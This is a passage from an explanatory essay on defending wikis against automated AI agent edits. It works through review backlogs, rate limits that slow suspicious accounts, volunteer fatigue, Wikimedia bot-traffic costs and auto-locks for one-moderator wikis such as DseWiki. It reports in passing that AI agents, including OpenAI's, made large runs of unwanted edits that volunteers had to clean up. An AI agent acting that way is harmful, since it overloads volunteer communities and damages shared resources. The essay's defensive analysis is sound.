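Blocking an account before discussing it is fair only if somebody reviews the block soon afterwards. Suppose an automatic filter blocks 40 accounts a day and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all takes ten hours a day. If reviewers have only four hours, they can review 16 accounts, and the other 24 join the queue. After 30 days, 720 accounts are waiting. If one in ten belongs to a person, 72 people are unable to edit while they wait for a review.

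Letting automatic blocks expire after a day would protect those people, but it would also let agents start again. Slowing a suspicious account down is often better than blocking it. If the filter limits the account to one edit every ten minutes, a newcomer fixing a few errors may hardly notice, while an agent that had been editing once a second makes 6 edits an hour instead of 3,600. This gives reviewers more time to catch up, and a wrong decision does less harm in the meantime.

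Volunteers also get tired, so *h* is not a fixed supply of hours. The Wikimedia Foundation says volunteers encounter agents first and have to clean up after them. It considers the volunteers resilient so far, but the editors Lebleu described were already struggling before anyone knew about OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites. Volunteers may work harder for a weekend to handle a rush of bad edits, but they can't keep that up for months. Some may quit, leaving more work for the rest.

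Paid staff only partly solve this, because bot traffic also takes up their time and the Foundation's money. In 2025, the Foundation reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since the previous year and made up 65% of its most expensive traffic. These bots were mainly reading pages, but engineers can't spend the time they use to handle that traffic on building better tools for moderators.

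### Wikis with one moderator

Another advantage of large communities is that somebody is usually awake. If one moderator checks a wiki once a day, agents that start at a random time will run for an average of 12 hours before the moderator sees them. At the pace of DseWiki's busiest week, they would make about 930 edits in that time. If 50 people also check once a day each, at independent, random times, somebody will look after about 28 minutes on average, when the agents have made only about 36 edits.

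A lone moderator also has nobody to deliberate with. On DseWiki, this could have made it quicker to stop the agents, since the moderator didn't need anyone's agreement. But nobody else could continue the work overnight, suggest a better way to delete pages or reconsider a mistaken block.

Small wikis therefore need limits that take effect when nobody is there. A site that normally gets one edit every six months could lock itself after 50 edits in a day and email its owner. At the pace of DseWiki's busiest week, the lock would have taken effect after about 40 minutes. The owner could have looked at the edits the next morning and kept or removed the lock. If the edits had come from people, the lock would have delayed them by a day at most, provided the owner read the email.

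Somebody would have to add this limit to very old software. Willison thinks the agents were using wikis that run on UseMod and its descendants, and UseMod 1.0 dates from 2003. Many site owners may not have the time or skill to change the code. But Helmut Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis, so one change might have protected all six.
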